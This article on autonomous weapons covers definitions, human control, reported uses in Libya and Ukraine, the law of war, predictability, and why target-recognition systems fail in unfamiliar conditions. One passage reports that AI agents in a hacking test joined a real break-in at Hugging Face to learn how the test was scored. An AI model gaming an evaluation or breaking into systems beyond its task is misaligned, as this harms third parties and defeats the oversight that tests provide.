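# Unanticipated effects of autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

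## Autonomous weapons and the rules that bind their users

An autonomous weapon is one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. People still design it, choose to use it and switch it on, but whoever switches it on may not know exactly what it will strike, where or when. Armed forces have had such weapons since at least the 1980s, mostly for attacking radars and shooting down incoming missiles. Cheap cameras and small computers now allow small drones to operate autonomously too.

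States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. They disagree on whether the existing law of war is enough or needs new binding rules, and on how much control a person must keep over a weapon whose effects that person cannot fully foresee. The best-known name for this standard is "meaningful human control", which has several rival definitions. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, described an older dispute about whether autonomy is bad for civilians at all in a 2013 report, which Rešlová excerpts in the law-of-war teaching case *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Some critics argued that robots could never meet the law's requirements, and that even a robot that could should not have power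 over life and death. Others thought that the technology, within proper bounds, might make war more humane and save lives on all sides.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The usual definitions depend on what the weapon does after activation, regardless of how advanced its software is. The US Department of Defense has had a directive on the subject since 2012. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the department's current definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Participants in the UN talks use the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS) and characterise the weapons by much the same functions.

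The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, explained the mechanism to states in a 2021 statement, which Rešlová also includes. The weapon is triggered by its surroundings, applying force when its sensors detect something that matches the "target profile" in its software, a generalised description of a type of target. The profile can be as simple as a radar frequency or as complicated as the patterns a neural network has learned from thousands of pictures of tanks. In either case, according to *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), the user neither knows nor chooses the specific target, or the timing or place of the force. Each application of force to one target is an engagement, and a single attack may contain several.

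This definition leaves out several weapons that people often confuse with autonomous ones. The pilot of a remotely piloted drone is far from the target but still watches the video, picks the target and fires. A homing missile steers itself, sometimes for many kilometres, toward an aircraft or ship that a person has already picked. The Pentagon calls such a weapon "semi-autonomous". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* bases the distinction on who selects the target, so a system is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without a person and has authority to do so. Some guided munitions are autonomous by this test, because their seekers search an area and pick a target in it.

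Landmines are harder to classify. Their surroundings also set them off, and James Vincent, in an article for The Verge that Rešlová reproduces, points out that they would count as killer robots under a loose definition such as "machines that target combatants without human oversight". But a pressure mine lacks the first step, identification. It reacts only to weight, so a soldier, a child or a cow can set it off. The difference is one of degree, though, and a sea mine set to respond to the sound of one class of warship is much closer to an autonomous weapon. Separate treaty rules already cover mines.

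The definition also excludes software that recommends targets to a human commander, since a person approves the strike and another weapon carries it out. Armed forces have reportedly used such software in Gaza and Iran. The concern there is how carefully people check its output.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often describe a person's role in using a weapon in terms of a control loop. A person is "in the loop" when the weapon cannot engage until that person has chosen or approved the target. A person is "on the loop" when the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while someone supervises and can stop it. A person is "out of the loop" when nobody can intervene after the weapon is activated.

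Only the first of these arrangements keeps a weapon outside the definition of autonomy. The US directive expressly includes systems that a supervising operator can override. US policy does not require the first arrangement, though many people believe it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive bans nothing, never uses the phrase "human in the loop", and puts most proposals for autonomous weapons through a demanding review by senior officials.

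The three labels describe a weapon at a given moment better than they describe a weapon model, because the same hardware can move between them, sometimes by a change of setting. The Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack quadcopter, can fly under manual control or steer itself with machine vision. Zachary Kallenborn, who researches drone warfare, told The Verge that "the Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". This similarity makes any limit on autonomy hard to verify from outside.

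The enemy can also cause the change by jamming the radio link, so that the supervisor is no longer on the loop as planned. The Department of Defense addressed a related danger in the 2012 version of its directive, which required designers of semi-autonomous weapons for unmanned vehicles to make sure that a system with a broken link would not select new targets by itself.

### Three kinds of system

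The oldest and least controversial use of autonomous weapons is the close-in defence of ships and bases. A missile skimming the sea may leave a crew only seconds to respond, and a large salvo presents more targets than people can handle one by one. So a radar detects the incoming object, a computer checks its speed and course against a profile, and a gun or interceptor fires while a crew member watches. The 2012 directive allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed installations and vehicles against attacks that were too fast or too numerous for a crew to counter, but it did not allow them to select human beings as targets.

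Loitering munitions that hunt radars operate further from their users. A loitering munition is a cross between a missile and a drone. It circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives and explodes. The standard example is Israel's Harpy, from the 1980s, which troops launch from the ground and which can stay up for up to nine hours, scanning for the emissions of air-defence radars. It needs this endurance because crews switch their radars off when they fear an attack and must eventually switch them on again. Its target profile is narrow, and Kallenborn notes of this class of weapon that a child walking down the street will not have a high-powered radar in a backpack. A camera with image-recognition software, however, could misidentify the child as a soldier.

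The newest group is drones that can complete an attack after losing their radio link. Jamming made them attractive in Ukraine, because a drone that needs no signal in its last seconds is hard to stop electronically. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of one, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot flew toward an old car, selected it on a screen, and let go of the control stick once a red flash showed that the system had locked on. An onboard computer can take over for the final 500 metres. Its neural network, which the company trained on hours of combat footage, recognises vehicles, tanks and flying objects.

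Under the definition above, this drone is closer to a homing missile than to an autonomous weapon because a person picked the car, though the press and the company both tend to call it autonomous. It would become an autonomous weapon if the software were allowed to pick the car, a change that might need little or no new hardware.

### What is known about use in Libya

Serious claims that an autonomous weapon has attacked people began with a UN report in March 2021. The panel of experts that monitors the arms embargo on Libya described fighting near Tripoli a year earlier, when forces of the UN-backed government, with Turkish support, drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. According to the panel, drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating troops and supply convoys. The panel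 said the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

Newspapers took this to mean that robots had hunted humans for the first time, but the passage supports much less. It lists several kinds of aircraft, joined by "or", and does not specify which one hit what. It also describes an ability to attack without a link to an operator, which does not show that anyone used that ability. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy, also notes that the panel did not say for certain that such systems killed anyone. Kallenborn thought the text "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald, of the war studies department at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could work that way but saw no proof that it had,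 and pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting.

Marketing material from the manufacturer, STM, described onboard machine learning that could act against targets such as a "vehicle, person etc." After the UN report came out, however, the company denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The Libyan case is therefore good evidence that a weapon with some autonomous functions reached a battlefield by 2020, but does not reliably show that it selected and killed anybody.

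### What is known about use in Ukraine

The record from Ukraine is better, though still one-sided. According to Just Security, in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous. It could reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. This account comes from Russia's opponent in the war and describes only what the weapon can do.

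The strongest case so far is a strike on Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times investigated the strike, and Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) gives Ukrainian investigators' reasons for calling the drone autonomous. It flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They carried a Jetson Orin, an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. The one in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, and experts who opened it reported finding terrain images for navigation and code that showed what kinds of object the system had learned to recognise and attack.

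A missing antenna shows that nobody was steering the drone or could call it off, but the same is true of an ordinary cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates. The evidence about target selection is the code, which only the Ukrainian side has described. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS nonetheless called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous system.

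Even if every detail is right, whether the drone was "fully autonomous" depends on what counts as its target. Russian operators had reportedly sent it to a specific petrol station, where the software was to pick out a propane tank. If the station was the target, a person chose it and the software selected only the point of impact, but if the tank was the target, the software selected it. The definitions do not say whether a target is a whole site or an object within it, so cases like this one will remain hard to classify. The deaths also do not seem to have come from mistaken recognition. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a building and exploded before reaching its target.

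Ukraine is moving in the same direction. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that its forces are testing systems in Russian-held Crimea that select targets independently. There are no reports of deaths from those tests. Ukrainian brigades also fly the Bumblebee, a drone from a company of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. It can work with or without a pilot, including under jamming, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). But according to Meduza, both armies have so far used machine vision on a large scale only for the last stage of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target.

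In 2021 the ICRC said that armed forces still mostly used autonomous weapons against military objects, for short periods, under close supervision and in areas without civilians. It also warned of interest in using them in cities with less supervision. A drone flown over Zaporizhzhia is an example of such use, because it had no antenna and so could not be supervised by radio.

### The rules, and whom they bind

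International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Its main treaty on targeting is the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (Protocol I). Some military powers, including the United States and Turkey, never joined it, but the basic targeting rules still bind them as customary law, which develops from the accepted practice of states.

Three of the rules concern attacks:

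- **Distinction** requires those who attack to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A petrol station, for instance, is a civilian object unless its military use or purpose makes it a military objective.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the civilian harm to be expected is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
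- **Precautions** are the constant care, and all the feasible steps, that attackers must take to spare civilians when they plan an attack and while they carry it out.

A fourth duty applies earlier, when a state develops or acquires a new weapon. Under Article 36 of Protocol I, the state must conduct a legal review to determine whether the law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances.

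All four are duties of people and states. A weapon has no legal obligations, so it can neither obey nor break the rule of distinction. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, the body in which states discuss autonomous weapons, affirmed in 2019 that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Boulanin and colleagues conclude that the user of an autonomous weapon needs enough control to be reasonably certain of its effects in an attack, and to limit those effects as the law requires. Much of the remaining dispute among lawyers and governments is over how certain the user must be.

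### An example: two hours over 100 square kilometres

In a hypothetical case, a commander sends a loitering munition to find and destroy air-defence vehicles in an area 10 km by 10 km within two hours. The munition's software compares images from its camera with a profile of such vehicles, and the munition dives at anything that matches.

The commander has chosen a type of target, a period and an area of 100 square kilometres, nearly the size of the city of Paris. The commander has not chosen which vehicle the munition will hit, or where that vehicle will be and whose house it will be near. The area will also change after launch, since a bus travelling at 40 km an hour can cross it in fifteen minutes. While the radio link holds, an operator may be able to watch the video and call off the dive. If the enemy jams the link, the munition carries on alone, and any judgement about distinction,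 proportionality and precautions has to rest on what the commander knew before the link failed.

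## What it means for an effect to be unanticipated

The commander in that example expects the munition to destroy an air-defence vehicle. If it does, the commander anticipated that a vehicle would be destroyed, but not which one, where or when. Whether someone anticipated an effect therefore depends on how precisely the effect is described. It also depends on whose expectations count, since an engineer may know of a weakness unknown to the commander, and on when those expectations are assessed, since an operator watching the video may see a bus that nobody could have known about at launch.

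An effect is unanticipated for a person at a given moment if that person does not expect it under the description that matters for the decision at hand. For a commander about to launch a weapon, that description is usually something like "civilians near the target will die", which is more specific than "something will explode" and less specific than a list of the victims' names.

An unintended effect can still be anticipated, as when a pilot bombs a bridge knowing that the blast will damage the houses beside it. "Unforeseeable" is stronger than "unanticipated" because it means that nobody in the same position could have expected the effect, even with reasonable care. People often fail to anticipate effects they could have foreseen.

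### Four cases

The simplest case is a malfunction. For example, a fin jams, and the munition falls on a farmhouse far from anything that resembles its target. The designers had tried to prevent this, and better engineering or maintenance might have helped.

A weapon can also work correctly in a situation its designers did not consider. The Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* describes an imaginary autonomous weapon that fires a rocket-propelled grenade at a suspected sniper's nest and kills ten civilians. Soldiers who had fought in the area would have known that the house was an unlikely place for a sniper, because glare from a nearby glass building obscured the view from that side of the street when patrols passed. No part of the weapon broke, but its programmers had not thought of glare.

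Even if an autonomous weapon recognises its targets perfectly, its user does not know which target it will hit, or when and where. For example, a munition might find an air-defence vehicle, its intended type of target, in a yard beside a clinic, where the commander did not know a vehicle would be. Boulanin and colleagues call this uncertainty a core problem with autonomous weapons.

Finally, people can foresee how likely an effect is without foreseeing the particular case. Suppose that in tests 2 dives in 100 hit something other than an air-defence vehicle, and that an army launches 50 munitions, each of which dives once. If the errors are independent and the battlefield resembles the test range, the army should expect an average of 50 × 0.02 = 1 mistaken dive. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The staff who approve the operation can anticipate that a munition will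 probably hit the wrong object, such as a lorry, but they can't anticipate which one or where.

An army often won't have even a figure like the 2%. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), uses its title phrase for failures that are inevitable but impossible to anticipate. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) points out that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a technical failure that nobody could specifically have anticipated, but that knowing all autonomous systems fail may itself be a reason to anticipate harm.

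Real incidents can be hard to classify. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia reportedly failed to get around a building. The public evidence does not show whether this was a malfunction in its steering or sensors, or a situation its makers had not considered and had never prepared it for.

### Technical and operational predictability

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, another UNIDIR study, Holland Michel (2020) asked what it means for a military AI system to be "predictable", a word diplomats were already using without an agreed meaning. Specialists now commonly distinguish technical from operational predictability. Technical predictability is how far a system performs in use as it did in testing. Operational predictability is how far a user can foresee what the system will do, and with what effects, in a particular place and time. Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability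 in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) summarises a paper in which the legal scholar Rain Liivoja discusses this distinction among several competing conceptions of predictability.

The munition is technically unpredictable if its error rate is 2% on the test range but 20% on a front where the enemy paints its vehicles differently. Even if the rate stayed at 2% everywhere, making the munition technically very predictable, it would still be operationally unpredictable, because the commander could not say which vehicle it would hit or who would be standing nearby.

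The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) similarly distinguishes a narrow sense of predictability, knowing the process by which a system works, from a broad sense, knowing the outcome of using it. The broad sense is close to operational predictability. The narrow sense is not quite the same as technical predictability, because people can understand a process without having test results for it, or have years of test results without understanding it.

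Operational predictability depends on the weapon, the setting and the user, so a laboratory cannot certify it once and for all. Spazian and colleagues note that it varies with the complexity of the environment and with how well the people involved understand the system. A commander can also raise it without changing the software. Reducing the munition's search from 100 square kilometres for two hours to one square kilometre for ten minutes cuts the product of area and time from 200 to about 0.17 square kilometre-hours, a factor of 1,200. The risk to civilians may not fall by the same factor, because they are not spread evenly, but one person with a surveillance drone can inspect a square kilometre shortly before launch.

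### Neighbouring ideas

Discussions of military AI tend to bundle predictability with several other qualities that can come apart from it.

Reliability is how consistently a weapon works without failing. The ICRC's example of a reliable but unpredictable weapon is a loitering munition that always finds and hits a radar, but whose user does not know which radar it will hit. A weapon can also be predictable but unreliable. For example, a gunner may know from long experience that one shell in ten of an old type will not explode. Nathan Wood, in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, holds that a system must be predictable to be reliable. The disagreement is mostly about the meaning of "reliable", because Wood is asking whether a particular user can rely on a weapon for a particular task, while the ICRC is measuring how often it fails.

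Wood's example of anti-radiation missiles shows that predictable behaviour can still be dangerous. These missiles generally lock onto the strongest radio source within their field of search and cannot tell a civilian source from a military one. If someone fires one where both are present, it may "predictably misbehave", and the fault is then the user's.

A system is explainable if people can say why it did what it did. *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Hua, 2020) separates unpredictable systems, which are difficult to anticipate, from inscrutable ones, which are difficult to explain afterwards. A neural network might recognise tanks correctly in repeated tests without anyone being able to say which features it relies on. A mine explosion is easy to explain afterwards, even though nobody knew who the victim would be.

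Traceability means that records allow people to reconstruct what happened and who decided what. It does not guarantee predictability, because a munition could log every image and every step of its software and still hit a target that nobody expected. Gunners have a good idea where an artillery shell will land, even though it keeps no log. Predictability also differs from controllability, which is the ability to direct or stop a weapon. Nobody can stop the shell once it has left the barrel, however predictable its path. The operator of the munition in the example can stop its dive while the radio link lasts, despite being unable to predict where it will dive.

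### Mines, shells, dogs and soldiers

An anti-personnel landmine has one of the simplest mechanisms of any weapon, and the ICRC grants that it may be highly reliable and, in the narrow sense, highly predictable. The soldiers who lay it know where it is but not who will step on it or when. The ICRC links this ignorance to the mines' indiscriminate effects and to the 1997 treaty that banned them. Fully understanding a weapon's mechanism is therefore not enough to anticipate its effects if the victim and the time are unknown.

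Gunners do not know exactly where an artillery shell will land, but they know the spread. They often describe it by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the average point of impact within which half the shells land. If the errors follow a normal distribution of equal width in every direction, the share landing within a distance r is 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²). With a CEP of 50 metres, about 94% land within 100 metres and 99.8% within 150. The gunners may not know who has just walked into that circle, so a shell can also hit people nobody foresaw. But they chose the circle's centre, and the shell is in the air for a minute or so, rather than the loitering munition's two hours. The loitering munition can strike wherever something matches its profile, so its possible points of impact have no such centre, and the commander may know very little about where they are.

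A guard dog has no specification, and nobody can inspect its reasoning. Yet its owner may know exactly what it will do when a stranger has no idea, and Wood uses this example to show that predictability depends on who is predicting. Wood adds that combat assault dogs can be highly reliable although they are opaque. This is a fair answer to the view that a weapon must be transparent to be usable. But the comparison is limited, because a handler's confidence comes from a leash and long acquaintance with one animal, and a dog can attack only one person at a time.

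Human soldiers are also opaque, and some panic, disobey or commit crimes. But a soldier sent to destroy an air-defence vehicle might hold fire if a school bus were beside it, even with no instructions about buses, because they understand the order's purpose. To do the same, the munition would need designers who had anticipated the bus or an operator with a working communications link.

Crootof (2018), in *Limits of Analogy*, finds all the usual comparisons misleading. Treating an autonomous system as just another weapon understates its capacity to act independently, while comparing it to a combatant, a child soldier or an animal overstates that capacity. Crootof concludes that lawyers cannot simply transfer the rules for any of these and that new law is needed. The comparisons still help with the narrower problem of prediction, because they show that not knowing how a system works is a separate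 problem from not knowing whom it will harm.

### Whether autonomous weapons are a special case

Some specialists think autonomous weapons are unpredictable in a way that other weapons are not. When UNIDIR published *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel said that all complex weapon systems fail, but that the failure modes of autonomous ones are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". The usual reply is that every weapon and every soldier is somewhat unpredictable, so only the degree of unpredictability and its bounds matter. This reply is stronger against some premises of the argument for a special difference than against others.

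One premise is that the weapon's surroundings trigger it, at a time and place the user does not know in advance. Mines have long worked this way, and the user's uncertainty varies greatly from weapon to weapon. The crew of a ship's defensive gun that fires only at fast objects heading for the ship has little doubt about what the gun will hit. The premise is a better argument for limiting area, time and type of target than for treating all autonomous weapons alike.

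A second premise is that nobody can completely test how some software will behave. Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, told states that autonomous systems are complex adaptive systems, which sometimes act in ways that only exhaustive testing could reveal, and that such testing is very expensive or impossible. Every repair or new feature can change the behaviour again. Generative AI would make the problem worse, according to Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, because it can introduce "uncontrolled non-determinism". Wallach concedes that nothing short of a law of physics is absolutely predictable. Nobody has tested a soldier exhaustively either, but officers have long experience of the mistakes that tired or frightened people make. That experience is a poor guide to image-recognition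 systems, which the ICRC observes make mistakes that a human never would. The premise holds for complex and learned software but applies much less to a simple radar-hunting munition.

The argument also relies on machines failing together. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in the United States warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly all at once. In the earlier example, 50 munitions with independent 2% error rates have less than one chance in a million of producing ten or more mistaken dives. If all 50 instead share a flaw that has a 2% chance of appearing on the day and sending them all to the wrong target, the expected number of mistaken dives is still one, but there is now a 2% chance of fifty. Ordinary munitions can also share a defect, such as a bad batch of fuzes, but those shells mostly land near a point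 somebody chose and fail to explode.

The last premise is that users must foresee a weapon's effects to use it lawfully. Hardly anyone disputes this, but people draw opposite conclusions from it. Wallach argued for a broad prohibition with perhaps a few exceptions. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) contends that the rule of distinction limits when and where commanders may use autonomous weapons but cannot justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. Wood describes an autonomous system clearing an enemy trench within strict limits of place and time. An army may shell such a trench without judging each shell afresh, and Wood thinks the same arguably applies to the autonomous system.

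The reply about degree and bounds is right that no clean line separates predictable weapons from unpredictable ones, but it is weak because it requires someone to know the bounds. Some bounds can be known without understanding the software. For example, a munition with two hours of fuel cannot strike after that, and its warhead can do only so much damage. Within those limits, a cautious commander has to consider the worst thing the munition could hit. That risk may be acceptable over open sea with no civilian shipping, even if the commander does not understand the software, but over a city the fuel limit rules out very little.

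### Predictability as a legal standard

Participants in the UN talks have repeatedly considered requiring autonomous weapons to be "adequately predictable" but have failed to agree on such a requirement. Liivoja traces how predictability went from a descriptive technical term to a proposed rule in those talks, and notes that national policies on military AI largely avoid the term.

Liivoja finds two points in favour of predictability. It has a basis in existing humanitarian law, since people cannot direct an attack or limit its effects if they have no idea what the weapon will do. It can also be assessed technically, which is less clearly true of a phrase like "human dignity".

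Liivoja's first objections to predictability as a test are that the term is open-ended and that criteria are difficult to set in advance. The ICRC illustrates the second difficulty with a self-driving car whose software labels an object "94% pedestrian". It is unclear whether 94% is enough or whether the figure should be 99.9%, and any such figure is only an estimate. Predictability is also hard to separate from reliability, traceability and explainability, so states could accept the same word but mean different tests by it.

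Liivoja's remaining objection is that armed forces benefit from being unpredictable to their enemies. An enemy who knows what a munition is designed to detect can hide the target, build a decoy or switch the target off, as radar crews do against the Harpy. This benefit conflicts less with a predictability rule if the rule specifies who must be able to predict the weapon, as with the dog and its owner. A munition could confuse the enemy by varying its route at random while its user remained confident about the area and the types of object it would attack. Some of the conflict remains because the enemy can capture and study a munition, and the narrow, stable target profile that reassures the user is also the easiest to imitate.

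A rule could also specify what has to be predictable. Hua endorses the legal scholar Alan Schuller's test of whether it is reasonably predictable that the weapon will comply with humanitarian law. A weapon could pass this test even if its individual choices surprised people. Hua mentions AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go and far surpassed human players. Anyone could have foreseen that it would beat a human opponent, even though few people could have foreseen its next move. The analogy is imperfect because war, unlike Go, has no fixed rules or undisputed winner.

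Liivoja concludes that any future agreement should spell out what predictability requires. For the munition and its 100-square-kilometre area, the drafters would have to decide whether the commander must foresee which vehicle it will hit, or only that it will hit nothing but air-defence vehicles. The munition might meet the second requirement in favourable conditions but could never meet the first.

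## How autonomous weapons come to act in ways nobody foresaw

A munition meant to hit only air-defence vehicles needs software that recognises them wherever it flies. Engineers cannot photograph every vehicle in every place, season and light, so they train the software on one sample of images, test it on another, and rely on the battlefield resembling both. Most unforeseen behaviour comes from a difference between the conditions the engineers worked with and those the weapon encounters. Weather, terrain, an enemy or another machine can cause this difference. The engineers can also cause it by changing the software after the tests or leaving something out of its instructions.

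### Unfamiliar conditions

Every autonomous weapon contains some model of the environment its designers expect. Its behaviour becomes unpredictable outside that environment, as a speaker explained at the expert meeting behind the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). Ordinary software has the same weakness. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a study for the think tank CNAS, describes how all the onboard computers on eight F-22 fighters shut down as the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The US Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Everybody knew that the date line existed, but no test had revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

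Image recognition is more exposed to this problem because nobody writes the rules it follows. During training, a neural network learns whatever patterns separate one class of image from another. Researchers test how well those patterns generalize by training a network in one set of conditions and testing it in another.

*ATRNet-STAR* is a large collection of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, taken by a drone in a city, a factory, a wood and two kinds of open ground. According to *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the best network identified 96.4% of the vehicles correctly when its training and test images came from the same mix of places. After training only on open ground, the same network scored 19.5% in the city, factory and wood. The best score by any method in those new scenes was 33.6%, and random guessing would score 2.5%. Accuracy also fell sharply when the viewing angle changed. The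 best score was 43.1% when the radar pointed down more steeply than in training, and 29.0% when it imaged the vehicles from new sides. Changing the radar band mattered much less, and a network trained on one band still scored 89.2% on another.

The tests show that a score above 95% can fall sharply when only the scenery changes. They did not measure how often a weapon would attack the wrong thing. Telling 40 models of car, bus and lorry apart is harder than most weapons' tasks, and a munition that confused two makes of van would do no harm. An army would also train its weapons on more than two kinds of open ground.

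Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), from European research institutes and arms companies, tested eight families of publicly available detectors in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*. They used 3,316 military video frames that nobody outside the project had seen. Drones filmed some of them over a military site in France, and ground cameras filmed the rest in Norway, partly in snow. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not identify which vehicles were tanks. The best scored nearly 30% on average precision, which measures how well a detector finds every object without false alarms. A perfect detector would score 100%. Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities improved the results from the air but worsened them from the ground. The team concluded that training on military images is still crucial, but did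 not test how well a detector trained this way would work in a country its makers had not filmed.

Changed conditions do not always make detection worse. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) compares detectors that find small drones by their heat, a task relevant to automatic air defence. On three datasets, detectors trained on the same dataset they were tested on scored between about 0.69 and 0.75 out of 1. Some fell below 0.095 on a fourth dataset, which was so difficult that even a detector trained on it reached only 0.418. But detectors trained on the difficult dataset did better on two of the other datasets than detectors trained on those datasets. Across the tests, the detectors consistently misidentified aircraft as drones, which would be dangerous in a gun that fired by itself.

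One remedy is to train on images of the region where the fighting will be. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, used generative AI to make labelled aerial pictures of a new region. This improved vehicle detection in that region by 4–23% compared with training on the old region alone. The method still needs real pictures of the new region, so the army must know where it will fight and have time to retrain.

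Armed forces have already encountered these difficulties in the field. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that when the US military's Project Maven first ran image recognition on drone footage from Somalia, in 2017, more than half the detections were wrong. During one raid, though, the software detected a person in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. The technology has improved a great deal since.

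### Recognising the background

A network can also reach the right answer for the wrong reason. If most of the training pictures of one vehicle show it on gravel, the network learns to treat gravel as evidence of that vehicle. Tests will not reveal the error as long as the test pictures show the same gravel.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured this effect in radar images. MSTAR, the older of the study's two image collections, shows ten types of military vehicle and has been the field's main benchmark for more than 25 years. A modern network identified 99.1% of its vehicles correctly. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and retrained the network on the thin frame of ground that remained. It still identified 73.3% of the vehicles correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

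Shaya went on to train networks on the open-ground scenes of *ATRNet-STAR* and to test them both there and in the new scenes:

| Network input | Accuracy in familiar scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

In new scenes the network did better with the background removed, so the background had been misleading it. But it still got about seven in ten vehicles wrong without the background, so the background explains only part of the sharp drop in accuracy. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more than one pretrained on ordinary photographs. *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) proposes a way to separate vehicle from background during training and reports better results on both collections.

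### Deception

An enemy looks for the conditions in which a particular weapon fails. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of radar recognition, lists jamming and deliberately altered signals among the things a system must withstand. Scharre adds hacking, false data, and what he calls behavioural hacking, in which an enemy learns how a system reacts and provokes that reaction. An error rate from a test range is an average over conditions the testers chose. It can be badly misleading when an enemy chooses the conditions, because a trick that works once will keep working until somebody notices and corrects the software.

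Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* describes the best-known example. Engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a detector on US Marines who walked around it. The Marines then tried to reach it unseen. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The detector caught none of them because it had learned what walking people look like. A 2026 detector might well do better against a box, but its makers cannot train it on tricks nobody has thought of yet.

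### Incomplete goals and limits

A machine can recognise everything correctly and still do harm because its instructions are incomplete. Participants at the ICRC meeting discussed a ground robot with strict limits on what it may attack but complete freedom to choose its route, so nothing would stop it from driving through a village. One speaker suggested letting a machine do anything except x, y and z, but such a list covers only the harms that the people who wrote it thought of.

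The famous story of a US Air Force drone that "killed its operator" in a simulation is false. News outlets reported in 2023 that the drone had done this because the operator kept forbidding it to strike. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who had told the story at a conference in London, later explained that it was a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied running any such simulation.

Better evidence comes from AI systems that are not weapons. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, a way of pursuing the task that its designers had not planned.

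A radar-hunting munition cannot plan or write code as those agents could, so the village case is the more realistic worry for weapons now in use. The risk grows as weapons gain more freedom to choose how to achieve their goals. Hua suggests directing that freedom towards good by programming a future learning weapon to minimise civilian harm as one of its goals. But the weapon could minimise only the harm its sensors detected, and they might miss people inside a building.

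### Learning and updates after testing

Test results describe software as it was when tested, but some systems keep learning in use. Hua explains that in reinforcement learning, a machine tries different actions and adjusts itself according to the results, so training and use can become a single process. This helps the machine cope with surroundings its designers did not foresee, and Hua thinks it might one day spare civilians. But two initially identical munitions could also behave differently after a month in different places.

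Engineers can limit the problem by letting a weapon learn in some functions, such as navigation, while keeping others fixed, such as the choice of targets. But navigation can also kill people, as the village robot shows. Even if a weapon learns nothing in the field, its makers will update it, and states have to decide when a change requires a new legal review.

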